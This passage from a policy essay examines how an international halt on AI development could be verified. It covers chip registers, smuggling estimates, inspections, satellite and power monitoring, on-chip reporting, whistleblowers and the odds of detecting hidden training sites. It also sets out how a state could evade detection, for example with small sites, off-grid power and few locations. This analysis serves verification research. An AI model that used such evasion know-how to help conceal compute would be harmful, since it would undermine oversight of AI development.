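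Koopmanschap and Barten divide inspectors' work differently, into three tasks: preventing the use of monitored chips to break the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips. They conclude that the search for undeclared chips will fail first as the computing needed for a dangerous model falls. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility and does not consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

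The mining ban depended mainly on searching for undeclared machines. All mining was supposed to stop, so there were no licensed mines to monitor, and manufacturers could keep selling machines inside China until February 2026.

The table gives a rough judgement of each method. A locally protected site is one that local officials hide from their own government.

| Method | Readiness in 2026 | Small off-grid site | Chips in an ordinary data centre | Locally protected site |
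|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Feasible for new chips, incomplete for old ones | Shows that chips are missing, but not where they are | Same | Same |
| Inspections | Possible now | Only with a lead | Yes, with full access | Yes, if outsiders come unannounced |
| Satellite images and heat | Works for large sites | Unlikely | Unlikely | Only if large |
| Power records | Possible with the utility's help | No | Unlikely | Only if outsiders see the records |
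| Network monitoring | Design stage | No | Only at a monitored site | Only at a monitored site |
| Whistleblowers | Possible now | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes, if they can bypass local officials |
| Intelligence | In use, but its reach is secret | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Chips that report their use | In development | Only if they stop working without permission | Yes, for equipped chips | Yes, for equipped chips |

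### Counting the chips

A chip register records each AI chip at the factory and follows it through testing, packaging and delivery to an approved data centre. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), one of the earliest detailed designs for checking rules on AI training, includes such a register so that nobody can quietly collect a large stock of chips. If the register shows 10,000 chips at a site and inspectors count 9,000, they know that 1,000 are missing, even if those chips are hidden beside a dam or in an army base.

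Koopmanschap and Barten think states could already track new chips, because so few companies can make them. They point to the chip factories, the lithography company ASML, and the three firms that produce the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron). If tracking failed, governments could halt production altogether.

A concentrated industry does not guarantee good records, however. Only a few companies made Bitcoin mining machines too, yet Chinese officials do not seem to have traced the machines in 2021. Somebody has to keep the register, and other parties have to be able to check it.

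Chips sold before the register began are a harder problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and traced about 78 per cent to their owners. Of the rest, 1.12 million were in China, and 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. (The worldwide total is larger than the 15.7 million H100-equivalents in the previous section, also from Epoch AI.)

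Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres covered only 15 per cent of the chips, although its researchers were looking for only the biggest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would locate many of the other chips but leave about a million unaccounted for.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to control AI development together, offers a more optimistic estimate. The AI Futures Project, which created the scenario, thinks the two countries could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, report that about 99 per cent of AI computing takes place in large data centres that governments could declare.

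Missing 1.5 per cent of 20.2 million chips would leave about 300,000 hidden, twice as many as the previous section's 100-day repeat of Grok 4 would need. The AI Futures Project accepts this because it calculates that a covert project would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with that many chips. But the 98.5 per cent is what two cooperative governments might achieve, and nobody has tried it.

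### What chip smuggling shows

There is better evidence on how well chip controls work today. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers still brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total AI computing. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

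Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It first added up the chips alleged in indictments and press reports to have left legitimate supply chains, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted this total down for allegations that may be false and up for undetected smuggling, and got a median of about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China by the chips each might sell in a year, which gave about 700,000.

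The two methods agree fairly well, but the ranges around both figures are very wide and some cases appear in both sets of evidence. The first method also depends on a guess that public cases cover about a quarter of the smuggling. No one has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its guess partly on the rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent in the main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note.

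American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that was sending them on to China. Epoch AI also describes press reports about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 does not prove smuggling, but a register should reveal gaps like this.

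Reselling export-controlled chips is legal in China, so smuggling has not needed much secrecy there. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) found 132 listings for such chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The server listings that gave stock levels averaged around 1,200 chips. If China had signed a halt and wanted it to work, it could shut down these sales, so the smuggling figures may overstate how many chips would be smuggled in under an agreement. If China wanted to cheat, dealers would have less reason to advertise, and the smuggling would be harder to measure.

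The uncertainty would also make it hard to check China's initial declaration of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that China had obtained roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories. Adding smuggled chips brings the total to between 1.5 and 2.8 million. If China declared 1.7 million, American analysts could not tell from these estimates whether the list was complete or left out a million. They would need customs records, sales records and site visits to narrow the range.

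### Inspecting data centres

Under most proposals, each state would declare its AI data centres and let the others inspect them. Inspectors would count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register, and check that idle equipment was off. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), governments could start physical inspections now because there are no technical obstacles. The most demanding inspections, which combine visits at short notice with continuous monitoring and tests that destroy samples of hardware, are not yet feasible.

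The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It compares declared stocks with what inspectors find, and also uses cameras, satellite images and environmental samples. A covert data centre gives off heat but leaves no chemical traces of the kind that can reveal nuclear work, so AI inspectors would lack environmental sampling, one of the agency's more useful tools.

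Inspections take a lot of staff. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that draw more than 0.1 megawatts. A team that visited two a week would cover about 100 a year, so visiting all 30,000 annually would take 300 teams. Those teams would still miss any site that isn't on a list of data centres, such as a container of chips beside a dam.

AI chips inside an ordinary data centre should be easier to find if inspectors can open every hall. Inspectors may need to look more closely than for a Bitcoin mine, because AI servers resemble the equipment around them. CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that Gansu province had warned against Bitcoin mining in national data centres. If miners could use state-backed data centres, inspectors would need to check those too.

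Some sites will be off limits for other reasons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that AI chips may share a building with other computing or be in sensitive military facilities. A cheating state could refuse entry to a military site by giving the same reason an honest state might have.

Inspectors also lose much of their advantage if the operator is warned in advance, as the miner Ben was in Sichuan. In 2025, the policy analyst Gregory Allen told a US House committee about chip smugglers who had passed off other servers as the missing ones after notice of an inspection. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare therefore include challenge inspections, in which inspectors can demand to see a suspect site. These would work well against a site that only local officials were protecting. They would work against a national government only if it let the inspectors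 in quickly, although a refusal would be a warning sign.

### Heat and electricity

Satellites can look for hidden data centres without anyone's permission. Researchers already use them to follow the construction of large AI sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as one layer of checks on company documents and building permits.

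A data centre is recognisable from above mainly by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat. It could fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, but would need large cooling towers or chillers that are rare on buildings that small. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of cooling as a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container and has no distinctive appearance.

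In one test, a computer program that searched satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Four sites are too few to establish a firm threshold, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis. Intelligence agencies may have better methods.

If the limit is roughly right, it is too high for a strict halt. At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, a site just under 10 megawatts could hold about 7,000 H100s, enough to repeat GPT-4's training run in less than 100 days. Wasil and colleagues call infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed data centres, but heat alone does not show whether a building houses AI chips, cold storage or a small factory.

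Electricity records have much the same weakness, and using them also requires cooperation. As in the search for Bitcoin mines, other steady loads cause false alarms. A site that draws 100 kilowatts would be one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers, and a site with its own generator would not appear in the records.

A government could hide a much larger load this way. Scher and Thiergart calculate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts, and note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce a similar amount of electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of that size would be hard to hide, but do not rule it out.

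Power readings are more useful at a declared site, where they put an upper limit on how much computing the operator could have done. A 5-megawatt data centre running for 100 days uses 12 million kilowatt-hours. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that is about 8.6 million chip-hours, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. If the operator declared only a tenth of that, inspectors would have reason to question the declaration. The estimate is too rough to reveal a small violation inside a large data centre.

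Hidden sites are easiest to find during construction. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines an extreme case, a data centre on the seabed. It recommends watching the few companies that make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables, because the site is much harder to detect once it is running. The same reasoning applies on land, where states that started collecting satellite images and equipment sales records only when a halt began would miss the construction of every existing site.

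### Monitoring traffic and the chips themselves

Chinese internet providers could find careless miners because a mining machine has to contact its pool all day. Training a model requires no such contact if all the chips are in one building, so a national search of internet traffic would be unlikely to find it, though it might detect training spread across several sites that exchanged data regularly. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) says the institute's own draft treaty did not deal adequately with such training.

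Most designs for network monitoring are instead for declared data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on the link between a data centre and the outside world. It would copy the traffic and process it into records that both parties trust, so that inspectors could later compare them with the operator's declared work. As of June 2026, the design was schematic. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, include similar network taps in a six-layer system. Some layers are on the chips, some are elsewhere in the data centre, and some rely on staff.

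Chips could also keep records of how they are used. In Shavit's design, built-in software occasionally saves a snapshot of whatever model is in the chip's memory. The developer keeps a record of how it trained the model, and an inspector checks whether that training would have produced the snapshot. The developer does not have to publish the model or its data. A developer who hid a large training run would have to explain snapshots that matched none of its declared work.

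*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that could report their location, their connections and how much computing they had done, but lists many open questions about how to build them. According to *Introducing Plan A*, monitoring technology for data centres could be ready in one to two years. Rodriguez and Cox report that it would initially cost a few billion dollars and add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre.

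None of this helps find a chip that is outside the system. A snapshot is useless until an inspector can collect it, and an operator at a hidden site has no reason to send in reports. Licensing could do more, because a chip that stopped working unless it regularly received a new authorisation would be less worth stealing, even for somebody who could power it from a private dam. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, three of which include this kind of licence. But millions of existing chips lack the feature, and someone with physical control of a chip might find a way around it.

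States would not have to wait for the technology, because they could switch chips off and check that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the last resort for any site that inspectors cannot monitor reliably. It is expensive because the chips then do no permitted work either. But inspectors can confirm that a machine has no power without knowing anything about the model it might have trained.

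### Whistleblowers and intelligence

A worker can report a site that has no meter, no network connection and no unusual cooling. Wasil and colleagues list employees, contractors and local residents as possible sources. Scher and Thiergart rate human sources, including spies and interviews by international officials, as highly feasible within a year.

Inner Mongolia's hotline for reporting miners sent tips to the regional government. That helps against a private operator or a corrupt county, but not if the government receiving the tip is running the site. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends secure channels for whistleblowers, some of them anonymous. For an international halt, at least one channel should lead to an organisation outside the whistleblower's country. A small site employs few people, so the government would quickly know whom to suspect, and the organisation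 might also have to offer the whistleblower a safe place to live.

Intelligence agencies can look for the people and money behind a project as well as its buildings. The same paper suggests watching for unusual hiring and chip rentals, and interviewing researchers and those close to them. This could work better for AI than it would have for Bitcoin, because a large training run needs specialists whose absence from normal work might attract attention. A Bitcoin miner needs little more than a supplier, an electrician and someone with spare power.

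It is hard to judge from public evidence how well intelligence agencies would detect secret AI projects. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* recommends that they follow developments in seabed data centres and research ways to detect them. Agencies could also raise false alarms, as American and British agencies did before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when they wrongly concluded that the country had stocks of banned weapons. A state that received a similar report about a secret AI project would need some way to check it before acting.

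### The chance of finding at least one site

Published work gives few numerical estimates of the chance of catching a covert AI project. Koopmanschap and Barten judge which detection methods work at which project size, but say the combined abilities of intelligence agencies are hard to estimate from public information. An invented example can still help show what a detection rate would mean.

Suppose a state has 40 hidden sites, and inspectors have a 5 per cent chance of finding each one in a year. If the discoveries are independent, the chance of finding at least one is

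1 − (1 − 0.05)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87,

or 87 per cent. But the average number found is only 40 × 0.05 = 2, which leaves 38 in operation. After five years, inspectors would have found about nine.

One confirmed site is enough to prove that a state has broken its promise, so inspections would probably warn a rival within a year. But finding two sites out of 40 achieves very little for a government that wants to shut down the computing. The Chinese campaign had the same problem once the large, open mines had closed.

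The 87 per cent figure also depends on independence, meaning that finding or missing one site does not change the chance of finding another. That is unlikely if one organisation hid them all, because the sites might share a method of concealment. Inspectors who cannot see through it at one site will probably fail at the others. The table shows how much this matters.

| Assumption about the 40 sites | Chance of finding at least one in a year | Average number found |
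|---|---|---|
| Independent, 5% each | 87% | 2 |
| Equally likely to be all poorly hidden (9.5% each) or all well hidden (0.5% each) | 58% | 2 |
| Inspectors find all of them or none | 5% | 2 |
| Independent, but half of all discoveries expose every other site | 87% | 26 |

In the first three rows, the average stays at two, but the chance of any warning falls from 87 to 5 per cent. Estimating the chance of detection by multiplying separate probabilities assumes the most favourable of these three cases. Combining several methods raises the same problem. Satellite images and power records may both miss a site because it is small, so two methods that each fail half the time can fail together more than a quarter of the time.

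The last row depends on what inspectors learn from each discovery. A hidden Bitcoin mine often belongs to one owner who knows nothing about other mines, so raiding it may not help inspectors find more. Sites that work on one AI model need common software and people who know how to run it, and they probably get their chips through the same channels. Epoch AI similarly assumes a fairly high detection rate for smuggling because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments. Investigators could also use a chip's serial number to trace its supplier and then other buyers.

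A covert developer could avoid much of this risk by using fewer sites. The 5-megawatt data centre from the previous section could match GPT-4's training run in less than six months. If inspectors had a 5 per cent chance of detecting it each year, they would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of finding it in that time.

The response to a discovery also depends on who was hiding the site. If a company broke its own country's rules, the police could question its staff, seize its records and go to the other addresses the same day. If the government was responsible, foreign inspectors would have to ask it for access to the remaining 39 sites, which would give it time to move the chips.
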